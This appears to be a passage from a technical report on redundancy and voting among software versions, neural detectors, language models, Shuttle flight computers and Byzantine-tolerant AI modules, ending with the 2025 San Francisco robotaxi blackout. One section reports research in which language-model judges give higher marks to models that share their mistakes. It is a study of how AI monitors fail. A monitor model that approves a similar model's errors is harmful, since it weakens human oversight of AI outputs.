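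On the 419 shared inputs, voting helped much less. Of the 48 versions, 18 (37.5 per cent) had the fault, and 31 per cent of the triples include at least two of those versions and therefore fail. This is Eckhardt and Lee's effect with θ at 0.375. If 25 or more of the versions had had the fault, voting would have increased the failures on those inputs.

Voting thus mainly protected against picking a bad version. The worst triple failed on 419 inputs, and the worst single version on 10,469. This protection is useful because the screening couldn't reliably identify the bad version. A version that fails on about 1 per cent of random inputs has about a 12 per cent chance of passing 200 of them, and one that fails on 419 in a million has a 92 per cent chance.

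Ron and colleagues tested only one specification and ran each combination of tool, model and language once. They also judged every version against a single reference program, so a mistake in that program could have passed as correct.

Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) had 12 language models solve 224 programming-contest problems in five languages for *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*. They discarded programs that failed three basic tests. Among the rest, average reliability was 0.88 for one program, 0.90 for a vote among three and 0.91 for a vote among five. Voting improved reliability by less than half as much as it would have if the programs had failed independently.

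Their results also show which differences help most. Three programs from one model achieved 27 per cent of the possible gain, and three from a mixture of models achieved 44 per cent. Mixing languages helped less, and asking a model for an unconventional solution made almost no difference. No combination beat the best single model, GPT-OSS, which reached 0.98 alone. The strongest pair, GPT-4.1-mini and GPT-OSS, reached 0.97.

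Different failures can also come from the same fault. For one problem about connected regions on a grid, 34 faulty programs failed in 16 different patterns. Most shared the mistake of using overall quantities, such as the size of the grid, without accounting for how its cells were arranged. Two such programs may seem to fail independently in one set of tests but fail together in the next.

### Seven neural networks looking at one street

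The clearest evidence about voting among learned components comes from Nagao and Machida's *Reliability Characterization for N-version Object Detection* (October 2026). They ran seven neural object detectors on 2,000 images from a simulated town and evaluated all 21 pairs and 35 triples.

They propose two measures, coverage and certainty. Coverage is the share of objects that at least one detector gets right, and certainty is the share that every detector gets right. Both measures also count false detections as objects, and a detector gets one right by not reporting it. Suppose two detectors examine an image of a person, a bicycle and a dog. Both find the person, only one finds the bicycle, and neither finds the dog. Coverage is then 2/3 and certainty is 1/3.

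Certainty is a lower limit on what any voting rule could achieve, and coverage is an upper limit, because no rule can recover an object that every detector got wrong.

Detectors with similar designs shared more of their errors. Three of the seven belong to the YOLO family, and two of these, YOLOv8n and YOLOv11n, were both wrong on the same 14.5 per cent of objects in an image, on average. For FCOS and SSD, which have different designs, the figure was 7.1 per cent. Ghanem's ratio gives a fairer comparison because it accounts for each detector's own error rate. Its lower bound is just over 4 for the YOLO pair and 1.8 for FCOS and SSD, so even FCOS and SSD, the pair with the highest coverage, were well short of independence.

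Using different detectors also raised coverage more than using different camera views. Running YOLOv8n on images from five cameras spread over 1.2 metres raised coverage from 0.81 to 0.90. Running five different detectors on one camera's images raised it to 0.96.

### The best voting rule depends on the detectors

Nagao and Machida compared three voting rules, which produce a final list of the objects reported by any detector, by a majority, or by all of them. They scored each list by mean average precision, which runs from 0 to 1 and penalises both misses and false detections. The best single detector with a published score, RetinaNet, reached 0.588.

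| Three detectors | Coverage | Certainty | Score: any one | Score: majority | Score: all |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv5n, YOLOv8n, YOLOv11n | 0.869 | 0.733 | 0.487 | 0.494 | 0.431 |
| YOLOv8n, RetinaNet, FCOS | 0.939 | 0.707 | 0.593 | 0.571 | 0.493 |
| RT-DETR, FCOS, SSD | 0.947 | 0.641 | 0.556 | 0.557 | 0.412 |

Accepting any one detector's report gave the best score for 31 of the 35 triples. A majority vote was best for the other four, three of which consisted only of YOLO detectors and SSD. Nagao and Machida recommend these two rules when coverage is high, because each detector then catches objects the others miss, and recommend requiring all three to agree when certainty is high. But the correlation behind the advice about unanimity is only moderate, and requiring unanimity never gave the best score in their data.

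Only one triple, the middle row of the table, beat RetinaNet alone, and only by 0.005. The triple with the highest coverage did worse than RetinaNet. High coverage means that at least one detector is right, but voting doesn't reveal which one. Four detectors, with at least two required to agree, did better, scoring 0.609. Adding SSD, the weakest detector with a published score, reduced this to 0.559.

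A designer also has to consider which error is worse, because a single score doesn't show this. Accepting any detector's report is the safest rule for not missing pedestrians, but it also accepts every detector's false alarms, and a car that brakes for all of them may be hard to use. All the images came from a simulator, so the choice of detectors and rule would need new tests on real streets.

In *Quantifying Correlations of Machine Learning Models*, Li, Sarna and Lin (2025) found that related kinds of model also tend to make correlated errors outside object detection. The researchers work for insurers, for whom one shared flaw could cause many claims at once. Random forests and XGBoost, both built from decision trees, made strongly correlated errors on house prices and on images. On the images, the errors of convolutional networks correlated only weakly with those of the other kinds of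 model. Li and colleagues also trained eight XGBoost models, each missing a different input, and their errors were still moderately to strongly correlated. They didn't tune the models for accuracy, so the pattern is more informative than the exact values.

### A law exam where voting lost

A majority vote is wrong when most voters make the same mistake. Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, gave 15 language models 305 multiple-choice questions with four options each. A majority vote of the models scored 0.843, lower than the 0.905 scored by the best single model, Gemini 3.1 Pro.

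At least one model was right on 98.4 per cent of the questions. But when models were wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87 per cent of the time on average. If the 15 models had erred independently, a majority would have been right on about 98 per cent of the questions.

Some of the hardest questions were unfair to every model because they depended on a document the models hadn't received or on a court ruling issued after their training.

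The majority vote beat 11 of the 15 models, whose average score was 0.746, so Manrique and colleagues overstate their result when they conclude that voting doesn't help. The vote lost to the four strongest models, partly because the weakest, at 0.577, counted as much as the best. As with the coding agents, voting helps someone who can't tell which version is good, but someone who already knows would do better to use the best model, or to let only the strong ones vote and test whether they beat the best model alone.

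Averaging numerical estimates also helps less when their errors are correlated. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions and reported an average correlation of 0.77, against a typical 0.1 to 0.3 between human forecasters. If three errors have the same variance and each pair has correlation r, the variance of their average is (1 + 2r)/3 times that of one error. Averaging would cut the variance to a third if the errors were independent, but only to 85 per cent if r is 0.77. The same formula applies to three cameras that estimate an aircraft's distance from the centre line.

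### Do better models make more similar mistakes?

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) report in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* that language models' mistakes become more alike as the models improve. If this held for learned components in general, the value of adding a second network would shrink as both networks improved.

Testing the claim requires a measure that accuracy doesn't inflate. Two independent models that are each right 90 per cent of the time agree on at least 81 per cent of questions, simply because both are usually right. Goel and colleagues therefore calculate

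(observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement).

Chance agreement is the rate at which two independent models of the same accuracy would agree if they spread their errors evenly over the wrong options. With four options and 90 per cent accuracy, it is 0.81 + 0.01/3 ≈ 0.813. If the two models actually agree on 90 per cent of questions, the score is (0.9 − 0.813)/(1 − 0.813) ≈ 0.46, where 0 means independence and 1 means complete agreement. The full version uses the probabilities the models assign to each option, so a near-tie counts differently from a confident answer.

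*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) supports the finding with a different measure: how often two models choose the same wrong option when both are wrong. Among 71 models on one leaderboard, pairs did so 60 per cent of the time, compared with the third expected by chance. More accurate models agreed more on their errors, and on a second leaderboard with 349 models this remained true after Kim and colleagues controlled for shared developer, architecture and size.

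In programming, however, Nogueira and colleagues found that stronger models' failures were less like those of other models. They suggest that strong models avoid the simple errors that weak models share. But programs from the same strong model still tended to fail together.

The format of the tests may explain part of the conflict. A strong model gets only the trickiest multiple-choice questions wrong, and these often have one tempting wrong option. A mistake in the answer key would also make strong models appear to fail together, because they would all choose the correct answer and be marked wrong. A program can be wrong in far more ways than an answer chosen from four options. The trend is therefore well supported for multiple-choice tests of language models, but it isn't a general law, and none of these studies followed object detectors as they improved.

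A learned monitor that resembles the component it checks is likely to approve some of that component's errors. Goel and colleagues had language models judge other models' answers without access to the correct ones. The judges gave higher marks to models whose mistakes resembled their own, even after the researchers controlled for accuracy. One judge, Qwen2.5-72B, marked the smaller Qwen2.5-7B as 71 per cent correct and a Llama model as 67 per cent, although the Llama model had done better on the multiple-choice version of the test.

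### How to measure dissimilarity

A reviewer who wants to know how different two versions are has several measures to choose from:

| Measure | What it compares | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Ratio of joint failures to the independent prediction (Ghanem) | How often both fail on the same input | Unreliable when failures are few |
| Correlation of failures (Ron and colleagues) | The same, on a scale from −1 to 1 | Undefined if either version never fails |
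| Agreement when both are wrong (Kim and colleagues) | Whether they give the same wrong answer | Ignores how often both are wrong |
| Chance-adjusted agreement (Goel and colleagues) | All answers, with the models' probabilities | Assumes that chance errors spread evenly over the wrong options |
| Coverage and certainty (Nagao and Machida) | Objects that any or all detectors get right | Mixes accuracy with similarity |

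For a two-out-of-three vote, the first measure is the most direct because the formula uses the joint failure rate. To find out how many joint failures the voter would accept as correct, a designer can also measure how often wrong answers agree.

Each of these values applies only to one pair of versions and one mix of inputs. Ghanem points out that standards for checking software define independence by separate techniques, managers and budgets, but two companies can meet all three conditions and still build on the same language model or train on the same public data. Nogueira and colleagues found that failures coincided more on extreme inputs than on ordinary ones, so tests on ordinary inputs can make two versions look more independent than they are on extreme ones.

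Disproving independence is much easier than establishing it. Suppose two sign readers each fail on one image in 1,000. If their failures are independent, both should fail on the same image about once in a million. That is 0.1 expected joint failures in 100,000 images, so finding ten would disprove independence. To support the one-in-a-million rate, however, a team would need about three million independent images with no joint failures.

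## Flight computers: several hosts that must agree

In the voting experiments, every version received the same stored inputs, and the researchers compared the answers afterwards. Flight computers have to agree while the vehicle is moving. They read live sensors, run on separate clocks and may have only milliseconds to overrule a bad command. Getting them to agree took a lot of engineering on the Space Shuttle, where four main computers ran identical conventional software and a fifth ran different software. Designers who want several learned hosts to vote must solve the same problems and some new ones.

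### Why the Shuttle had four

According to the NASA Office of Logic Design's *Top-Level Design Drivers/Requirements*, a wrong command that drove a control surface to its limit could destroy the Shuttle in as little as 10 to 400 milliseconds, depending on the phase of flight. The crew could not react that quickly, and because the airframe was unstable, they could not fly it without a working computer. The Shuttle also had to land on a runway without engine power, so it needed a more capable backup than the crude ones earlier spacecraft carried for parachute descents. NASA therefore required the electronics to stay fully capable after any one failure and to allow the crew to return safely after any two.

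On earlier spacecraft, built-in test circuits had often failed and led to false conclusions about the units they tested. NASA preferred to find faults by comparing units that did the same job. It wanted a fourth unit so that, after one failed, three would remain and two could outvote a second faulty one.

The designers considered two looser arrangements. In the first, a single set of equipment would command every actuator, and a separate load limiter would hand control to a standby when the structure was in danger, much as the X-62A's limit monitor hands control to the safety pilot. They dropped this arrangement partly because the signs of danger varied between and within flight phases. In the second, four sets of equipment would each use their own sensors, and the actuators would even out small differences between their commands. This required exact knowledge of the vehicle, whose design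 kept changing. The designers eventually chose four computers in lockstep, which they had at first considered too complex.

### Keeping the computers in step

The basic premise is that identical computers that receive identical inputs and execute identical instructions will compute identical outputs (Cox, 2007, *Shuttle Architecture and Identical Inputs*).

To get identical inputs, the computers received data from each other's sensors. Computer 1 requested a reading from rate gyro 1 over its own data bus, and computers 2, 3 and 4 picked up the reply from the same bus. The others did the same with their own gyros. All four computers then had all four readings and applied the same rule for choosing among them, such as taking the middle value.

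The computers stayed in step by synchronising at set points in the software. According to the NASA Office of Logic Design's *Data Processing*, each computer stopped at these points, signalled the others and waited for their signals. If a computer's signal did not arrive within a time limit, the others carried on and declared that computer failed. Johnson's *Space Shuttle General Purpose Computer (GPC) Case Study* reports about 440 cross-checks a second, and says the others voted a computer out only after it missed two signals in a row.

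A message can also reach three computers and miss the fourth. If only three used the data, the four outputs would diverge even though all four computers were working. So the computers exchanged reports on each transfer, and either all of them used the data or none did. They also used these reports to locate faults, attributing an error to a computer if it alone reported the error and to the bus or the sensor if several computers did.

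### Finding the faulty computer

Sklaroff, in *Redundancy Management Technique for Space Shuttle Computers*, a 1976 paper from IBM, describes how the computers compared their results:

1. Each computer added up its critical commands for the current cycle to get a single number.
2. It sent this number to the others.
3. Each computer compared the numbers it received with its own, bit by bit.
4. After two successive mismatches with the same computer, it voted that computer failed.
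5. Two or more votes set a latch in the accused computer's hardware and lit a warning for the crew.

The comparison used less than 0.2 per cent of the processor's capacity. Software could safely do the comparing, because a computer too faulty to check the others would probably also send wrong commands, and the others would vote it out. Dedicated circuits counted the votes, so a failed computer did not have to detect its own failure.

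Once only two computers remained, they had to rely on self-tests to find the faulty one. The tests that fitted into the flight program's budget caught about 89 per cent of critical failures in the central processor. Sklaroff calculated that a pair of computers is no more reliable than a single computer if its tests catch half of all failures, and less reliable if they catch fewer.

A computer that was voted out shut off automatically only if the crew had enabled this feature. Cox notes that a computer dropped from the set went on commanding the same buses as before. NASA ruled out reassigning the buses automatically because it did not want any failure to give a faulty computer more control. A rejected computer could therefore keep sending bad commands to its share of the actuators, and something downstream of the computers had to stop them.

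### Voting at the actuator

A single voter between the computers and the actuators could have blocked those commands, but the whole system would then depend on it. If the voter and each of three hosts work with probability 0.99, and the system needs the voter and at least two hosts, it works with probability 0.9997 × 0.99 ≈ 0.9897, slightly worse than one host alone. A voter is normally much simpler than a host and so fails less often, but the system still can't be more reliable than its voter.

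The Shuttle had a voter in each critical actuator, and for the aerodynamic surfaces the voter was hydraulic. Four channels, each taking commands from a different computer, pushed together on a first stage that controlled the main power actuator. If one channel pushed to its limit, the other three overpowered it. The actuator also measured the pressure difference at each channel and bypassed any channel that opposed the others for too long.

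*Failure-Tolerant Avionics for Crewed Space Systems* (Hodson, Loveless and colleagues, 2024), NASA's guidance on the subject, calls this masking, as opposed to detection. A system that relies on detection must find the faulty part before it does harm. Masking keeps bad output from having any effect even before the faulty part is found, so it suits failures that would do harm quickly. On the Shuttle, a faulty computer could send wrong commands for any number of cycles without affecting the flight, so the other computers had time to wait for a second mismatch before they voted.

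Because the vote happens at each actuator, a broken voter affects one control surface instead of all of them. But the power actuator behind each vote is still a single part, and the Shuttle could hardly do without some of its surfaces. Also, if only two channels were left and they disagreed, they pushed against each other until the crew reset one.

Hodson and colleagues also explain how to count redundancy by dividing a system into fault containment regions. Each region contains the parts that a single fault can disable together because they share a power supply, a clock or a circuit board. Four computers on one unprotected power bus count as one region, and a system required to survive two failures must survive the loss of two regions, however many boxes each contains. Their guidance deals mainly with physical faults, but they list common software, which the Shuttle's four computers had,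 among the causes that can defeat several regions at once.

### When the crew would engage the fifth computer

In Sklaroff's account, the fifth computer did only non-critical work. Chevers writes in *Shuttle Avionics Software Development Trials, Tribulations, and Successes* that a review panel then judged flying without a backup an unnecessary risk, because the synchronisation was complex and there was no direct manual control. According to the NASA Office of Logic Design, the other concern was a software error common to all four machines. In a companion paper, Humphrey and Price estimate that testing every combination of branches in the primary software would have taken more than 10,000 years of computer time.

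A different contractor wrote the backup software, which covered only ascent and return. It monitored the same sensors as the primary computers so that it could take over at any moment. It also took a small amount of data from the primary computers, but first voted on the four copies and checked that the result was reasonable. It passed no software data back, so an error in the backup could not spread to the primary system.

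Only the crew could engage the backup, by pressing a button on either hand controller. An early design for the Shuttle would have switched to a backup automatically, but Tomayko (1988), in *Computers in Spaceflight*, reports that engineers abandoned the idea because a software fault could trigger the switch too soon. Erminger and O'Roark (1987), in *Data Processing System Principles and Interfaces*, a NASA training workbook, list when the flight rules told the crew to press the button:

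- All four primary computers had stopped, or each was running on its own, out of step with the rest.
- The commander judged that the vehicle was out of control.
- During ascent, the vehicle was diverging from its trajectory. In the first 90 seconds the crew had to engage the backup, because NASA believed they could not fly by hand at that stage. Later they could try manual control first.
- During ascent, the planned roll manoeuvre did not begin.

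In the last three cases, the four computers might all have agreed. Comparing them could not reveal a bug they all shared, so the crew had to judge by what the vehicle was doing.

The path to the backup had single points of failure too. If one particular control bus was lost, the backup couldn't receive the crew's request to engage it, and if another power bus was lost, all the computers ignored the request. If the backup lost track of the primary system, it estimated the Shuttle's position without sensor data. After 10 or 45 seconds of this, depending on the phase of flight, the rules no longer allowed the crew to engage the backup.

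The backup was not fully independent either. Its developers reused data from the primary system's tests to save money. In one test case the two systems agreed closely and both were wrong. Chevers says the error would not have had a major effect on the flight, but the team did more of its own analysis afterwards. The backup proved useful on the first launch day, when it failed to synchronise with the primary system a few hours before lift-off. The cause was a timing error in the primary system. When Chevers wrote, no crew had needed to engage the backup.

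The Airbus A320 and the Boeing 777 use dissimilar computers all the time, without a pilot having to activate them. The A320 divides its control surfaces between two types of computer with different processors and different software. Each computer has a command channel and a monitoring channel. If the two channels disagree, the computer shuts down and another takes over. The 777 has three primary flight computers, each with three lanes built around different processors. Different compilers translate the same source code for the three lanes, which guards against compiler errors but not against mistakes in the source code.

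### Exact and inexact votes

The Shuttle's comparison was exact, so a difference in a single bit counted as a mismatch and nobody had to choose a tolerance. Dissimilar programs rarely produce outputs that match bit for bit, even when both are right, so comparing them requires an inexact vote, which accepts values that agree within a chosen tolerance.

Comparing commands within a tolerance can fail to show which host is faulty. Suppose the tolerance is 1 degree and three hosts command 0, 0.9 and 1.8 degrees. The host commanding 0.9 agrees with both of the others, but they don't agree with each other, so it is unclear whether any host is faulty, or which one. Taking the middle value, 0.9 degrees, gives the system a command to use without having to decide this.

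Hodson and colleagues combine both kinds of vote in an example lander with three altimeters and three flight computers. The computers first exchange the altimeter readings until all three hold the same set, bit for bit. Each then takes the middle reading. The exchange needs two rounds because an altimeter's data may reach different computers in different forms.

### Byzantine faults

A Byzantine fault is one that appears differently to different observers, such as when a host sends one value to a second host and a different value to a third. It can occur without malice, for example when one receiver reads a weak electrical signal as a 1 and another reads it as a 0.

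In a hypothetical version of the lander, the two good altimeters read 110 and 120 metres, while the faulty one's reading arrives as 100 at the first computer and 900 at the second. Each computer takes the middle of its three readings, so the first gets 110 and the second gets 120. Both values are sensible, but an exact comparison would find a mismatch between two healthy computers. The Shuttle's rule for blame has a similar weakness, because if only one computer were unable to read a marginal signal from a sensor, the rule would count the error against that computer.

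Exchanging the received values solves this only if there are enough hosts. Suppose A sends its value to B and C, and any one of the three may be faulty. A sends "left" to B and "right" to C. B and C then exchange what they received, so B has "left" from A and a report from C that A sent "right". B would have the same two messages if A were healthy and had sent "left" to both, but C were faulty and misreported it. B should follow A in that case, and since it can't tell the two cases apart, it has to choose "left" in both. By the same reasoning C chooses "right", so the two healthy hosts act differently.

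A fourth host, D, breaks the tie. If A is faulty and sends "left" to B and C but "right" to D, after the exchange B, C and D all hold two "lefts" and one "right", so all choose "left". If D is faulty instead, B and C still hold two "lefts" each, whatever D sends them.

Marshall Pease, Robert Shostak and Leslie Lamport proved in 1980 that tolerating f such faults takes at least 3f + 1 hosts, so one fault takes four hosts and two faults take seven. If 3f hosts were enough, three computers could each simulate f of them and tolerate one fault among the three, which the example shows is impossible.

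Digital signatures remove the ambiguity. If A signs its messages and C can't forge the signature, C can show B a signed "right" only if A sent one, and that proves A faulty. Three hosts can then tolerate one fault, provided every message arrives within a known time. If messages may be late, tolerating one fault again takes four hosts. When up to f of N hosts may be faulty, a host can safely wait for only N − f replies, because the faulty hosts may never answer. But the missing replies may belong to healthy hosts that are slow, so up to f of the replies it received may be from faulty ones. The healthy replies must outnumber the faulty ones, so N − 2f must be greater than f, which means N must be greater than 3f.

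### What changes when the hosts run learned models

Identical inputs matter even more when the hosts run learned models. Two cameras that each take 30 frames a second can capture their frames up to 33 milliseconds apart, and a car at 20 m/s travels 0.67 metres in that time. As on the Shuttle, the remedy is to send every frame to every host and have all the hosts finish one frame before any starts the next.

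Even then, the outputs may differ in the last digits, because computers round after each addition, so the order of additions can affect the result. In 32-bit floating-point arithmetic, (100,000,000 + 1) − 100,000,000 gives 0, while (100,000,000 − 100,000,000) + 1 gives 1. A neural network adds up millions of products, and parallel processors may add them in varying order. The resulting differences are usually tiny, but if each host brakes when an obstacle's score reaches 0.5, a host that computes 0.5000001 will brake and one that computes 0.4999999 won't.

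An exact vote works if engineers fix the order of the additions and run identical networks on identical chips. But that vote catches only a broken chip, not a mistake that all the copies have learned. Networks that differ enough to catch each other's mistakes will not match bit for bit, so the Shuttle's exact comparison won't work for them.

Inexact voting can fail when there is more than one right answer. Suppose an obstacle lies 30 metres ahead and the car must shift 2 metres sideways to clear it. Three hosts propose heading changes of −5, +5 and +4.8 degrees, where minus means left. Any of these would clear the obstacle. Their mean is 1.6 degrees, which shifts the car only 0.84 metres, so it hits the obstacle. The median is 4.8 degrees, which shifts the car 2.5 metres, enough to clear the obstacle.

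The median is safe here only because two hosts chose the same side. If the two good hosts command −5 and +5 and the faulty third host commands +0.5, the median is the faulty command. Middle-value selection guarantees only that the result lies between two good values. That is enough for an altimeter, since any height between two good readings is about right, but a command between two good ways around an obstacle can lead straight into it.

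A voter can choose an action that no host proposed, even when all three hosts are healthy. Suppose one host plans to pass on the left without braking, another plans to pass on the right without braking, and the third plans to brake hard in a straight line. A voter that takes the median of steering and braking separately will choose to go straight without braking.

The voter therefore has to treat each plan as a whole. It can first find the manoeuvre most hosts chose (left, right or stop) and then choose a steering angle from that group. It should keep to that manoeuvre until the car has passed the obstacle, because otherwise a host that changes its plan halfway may swing the majority to the other side.

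### A 2025 proposal for AI modules

deVadoss and Artzt (2025), in *A Byzantine Fault Tolerance Approach towards AI Safety*, propose to run 3f + 1 AI modules in parallel and act only on what 2f + 1 of them accept. They recommend Practical Byzantine Fault Tolerance, a protocol by Miguel Castro and Barbara Liskov for keeping copies of a computer service consistent:

1. One module, the leader, sends its proposed output to the others.
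2. All modules tell each other that they have received the proposal and are prepared to accept it.
3. A module that has seen 2f + 1 such messages announces that it commits to the proposal. Once enough have done so, the system acts.

If the leader fails, the others replace it and start again. With four modules, any two groups of three share at least two members, at most one of which can be faulty, so two conflicting commands can't both be approved. For a system of five modules, deVadoss and Artzt would act after "at least 3 (or 4)" have approved. Three is too few, because two groups of three may share only one member, and that member may be the faulty one.

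Tolerating a single fault takes four times the computing of one module, and each decision has to wait for three exchanges of messages. deVadoss and Artzt give no measurements, but if an exchange took 2 milliseconds, the protocol would add 6 milliseconds, during which a car at 20 m/s travels 12 centimetres. If the leader goes silent and the other modules wait 100 milliseconds before replacing it, the car covers 2 metres before the second attempt begins. For very quick decisions, deVadoss and Artzt suggest either a plain two-out-of-three vote, which is less fault-tolerant, or acting at once and undoing the action if the modules fail to agree. The second option suits reversible actions such as database entries, but not a car's swerve.

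Deciding what the modules should agree on is harder. In the protocol's original use, every host runs the same predictable program, so the hosts only have to agree on which request to process next to compute the same answer. Here the leader proposes a judgement made by a learned model, and a module that only confirms receiving it adds nothing to safety. deVadoss and Artzt say that the other modules should validate the leader's output, but don't explain how a module that would pass on the left should judge a proposal to pass on the right. Their shortcut of comparing hashes, which are short digital fingerprints of the outputs, works only when the outputs match exactly, because even 4.8 and 4.80001 have completely different hashes.

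One of deVadoss and Artzt's own examples shows another difficulty. Four of five modules classify an object on the road as a plastic bag, the fifth as a person, and the car drives on. This is the right result if the fifth module is faulty, but the wrong one if the object really is a person. deVadoss and Artzt discuss this trade-off and suggest requiring unanimity for very sensitive actions. For a car, that could mean driving on only if every module agrees that the road is clear, but then one faulty module can stop the car.

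### If more than f modules fail at once

The guarantee holds only while no more than f modules are wrong at the same time. deVadoss and Artzt concede that it is "void" if one flaw affects more, and recommend different designs, training data and suppliers. How much that helps depends on how many errors the modules still share. In this invented example each module is wrong in 1 per cent of decisions, and the last column assumes that a tenth of those errors have a common cause that affects every module:

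| Modules | Faults tolerated | Guarantee fails, independent errors | Guarantee fails, a tenth of errors shared |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1 | 5.9 in 10,000 decisions | 15 in 10,000 |
| 7 | 2 | 0.34 in 10,000 | 10 in 10,000 |
| 10 | 3 | 0.02 in 10,000 | 10 in 10,000 |

If errors are independent, going from four modules to ten cuts failures by a factor of about 300. If the modules share a tenth of their errors, the same change cuts failures by only a third, and adding more modules would have almost no effect.

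Real overlaps can be much larger. Of Ron and colleagues' 48 AI-written programs, 18 failed on the same inputs. Four programs picked at random from the 48 have a 48 per cent chance of including at least two of those 18. A system built to tolerate one fault would then have two or more on those inputs. The figure doesn't apply to learned modules, but it shows how badly the assumption can fail.

deVadoss and Artzt cite the Shuttle as evidence that redundancy and voting work in practice. Its four voting computers ran conventional software, however, and the paper's examples with AI modules are all hypothetical. They also point out that NASA guarded against a shared bug with different software in a fifth computer, and suggest adding a simple rule-based system beside the neural networks in the same way.

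A conventional fallback would also be useful when the modules can't agree. If two of four modules share an error, the two healthy ones can't reach the required three votes, and neither can the faulty pair unless a third module votes with them. Without three votes, the protocol blocks both the right command and the wrong one. The actuators then receive nothing new, just as when a single host stops sending commands, and the fallback has to determine what the vehicle does next.

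## San Francisco, December 2025: when stopping safely blocked the streets

A driverless car that can't determine its next move usually stops and sends a person a request for help. This works well for one car, but on 20 December 2025 a blackout in San Francisco put a whole fleet in that position within a few hours, and stopped cars held up buses, firefighters and an ambulance. The cars belonged to Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Google's parent, Alphabet. Waymo operated about 1,000 cars in the city, according to Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025).

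### The afternoon and evening

A fire at a substation of the utility PG&E cut power to about 130,000 customers, nearly a third of the city. Smart Cities Dive (2025) gives PG&E's times for the outage. Most other times come from two filings to the California Public Utilities Commission, which regulates robotaxi services. Waymo (2026) wrote the first on 30 January. The city's transport agency replied two weeks later in *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026), also on behalf of the fire, police and emergency departments.

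| Time | Event | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 12:00 pm | Some traffic signals are already dark | Waymo |
| 1:09 pm | The main outage begins, and peaks two hours later | PG&E |
| 2:20 pm | The first fire crew reaches the substation and has to move a Waymo car that is blocking traffic | SFMTA |
| About 3 pm | Waymo starts recalling cars because its own facilities have lost power | Waymo |
| About 5 pm | Requests for remote help rise far above normal | Waymo |
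| 5:14 pm | An ambulance sets out, meets a disabled Waymo car and arrives 40 minutes late | SFMTA |
| 5:43 pm | Dispatchers report a Waymo car fully blocking a street near a fire | SFMTA |
| 5:55 pm | Waymo suspends its service | Waymo |
| 6 to 8 pm | The city receives more reports than at any other time that day | SFMTA |

SFMTA counted 42 incidents involving driverless cars between 2 pm and midnight, compared with six on the previous Saturday. In seven of the 42, a stationary Waymo car blocked a bus or tram, delaying one by 41 minutes. The agency thinks the true number of incidents was much higher because its staff had more urgent work than writing reports. It also concedes that it can't always separate the harm caused by the cars from that caused by the blackout.

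### What the cars were waiting for

Waymo programs its cars to treat a dark traffic signal as a four-way stop. Sometimes, particularly in a blackout, a car also sends a request to a remote assistant, a person who looks at the scene and confirms that it is safe to cross. The assistant only gives advice and the car still does the driving, but it waits until the answer comes.

Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world*, published three days after the outage, says the company's cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that Saturday. But the blackout produced a "concentrated spike" in requests, and the resulting backlog left some cars standing at junctions. According to the later filing, 829 cars operated in the affected area between noon and 11 pm. They made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more that met the regulator's definition of a car unable to proceed without outside help. In over 96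 per cent of these stops, the car then drove on by itself.

None of these figures measures how often the procedure failed at a dark signal. The 1,593 stops include some caused by ordinary congestion, and a car that waited ten minutes before crossing may still count among the 7,000 successes. Waymo hasn't published the number of requests or the length of the stops. The county transportation authority (SFCTA) says in its summary of a city hearing that over 1,500 robotaxis stalled, but it seems to have mistaken the number of stops for the number of cars.

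Witnesses saw cars stopped with their hazard lights on, some short of the junction and some in the middle of it. One resident told Fortune that five Waymos were crowding the junction outside his flat, and that his Uber driver had to swerve between them. Waymo and the city disagree about how many cars emergency crews moved. Waymo knows of two, while the city documented at least four. SFCTA counts at least 63 manual retrievals in total, by anyone.

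Nobody has established what part the mobile networks played. Axios reported that the blackout knocked out cellular service, and several experts suspected that the cars had lost contact with their remote assistants. LightSource's *WTF happened to Waymo during the blackout* treated a company spokesperson's remark as apparent support for this theory. Waymo's later accounts mention only the backlog. A car with no connection can't send a request, so some cars must still have been connected for the backlog to form. But weak connections could have slowed many of the exchanges, and Waymo has published nothing that rules this out.

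### One pool of people behind every car

For a single car, waiting at a dark junction was cautious and probably acceptable, because help normally came promptly. But all 829 cars depended on the same assistants, the same queue and, to some extent, the same mobile networks. They also ran the same rule about when to request help, so one blackout triggered it across the affected area. This was a common-cause failure like the one in Ariane's two inertial units, except that each car's fallback worked roughly as designed.

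Waymo had few remote assistants for the size of its fleet. Its paper *Advice not control* (2026) says that about 70 were on duty worldwide at any time in February 2026, for 3,000 vehicles, or one for every 43. If the same number had been on duty in December and had worked only on San Francisco, each would have had about 12 of the 829 cars to look after. At the hearing on 2 March, Waymo declined to give supervisors the ratio of remote operators to vehicles.

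The overload spread to the telephone line that emergency crews use to get a stuck car moved. City dispatchers called it 31 times and spent over two and a half hours on the calls, mostly on hold. One call lasted 53 minutes. Waymo told the hearing that the surge in requests from cars had also delayed answers on this line, so the fallback for a stuck car failed at the same time as the cars' own fallback. SFMTA describes a smaller incident in June 2025, when dispatchers made five calls, totalling 38 minutes, without getting an effective response.

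### How a queue gets out of hand

Suppose a blackout raises a fleet's requests for help to 100 a minute and its assistants can answer 60. The queue grows by 40 cars a minute. After three minutes, 120 cars are waiting, and the next car to join will wait two minutes (120 ÷ 60), long enough to count as a stop under the regulator's definition. After ten minutes, 400 cars are waiting, and the next will wait nearly seven minutes.

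The queue takes longer to clear than to build up. If requests fall to 50 a minute once 400 cars are waiting, the assistants shorten the queue by only 10 cars a minute and need 40 minutes to clear it. A similar backlog may explain why reports to the city peaked after Waymo had suspended service. Suspension stops new trips, but cars already on the road still have to get through dark junctions to reach a parking place.

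The calculation assumes that requests keep coming at the same rate, but a waiting car sends no new ones. In a fleet of 1,000 cars that each send one request for every ten minutes of driving, the queue levels off at 400 cars, because the 600 still moving then send the 60 requests a minute that the assistants can answer. Two-fifths of the fleet would be stopped at any moment until the signals came back on. If each car sent a request every 20 minutes instead, the fleet would send at most 50 a minute and no lasting queue would form.

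The order of answers matters too. If a waiting car has two others stuck behind it, answering those two first achieves nothing.

### Software or management?

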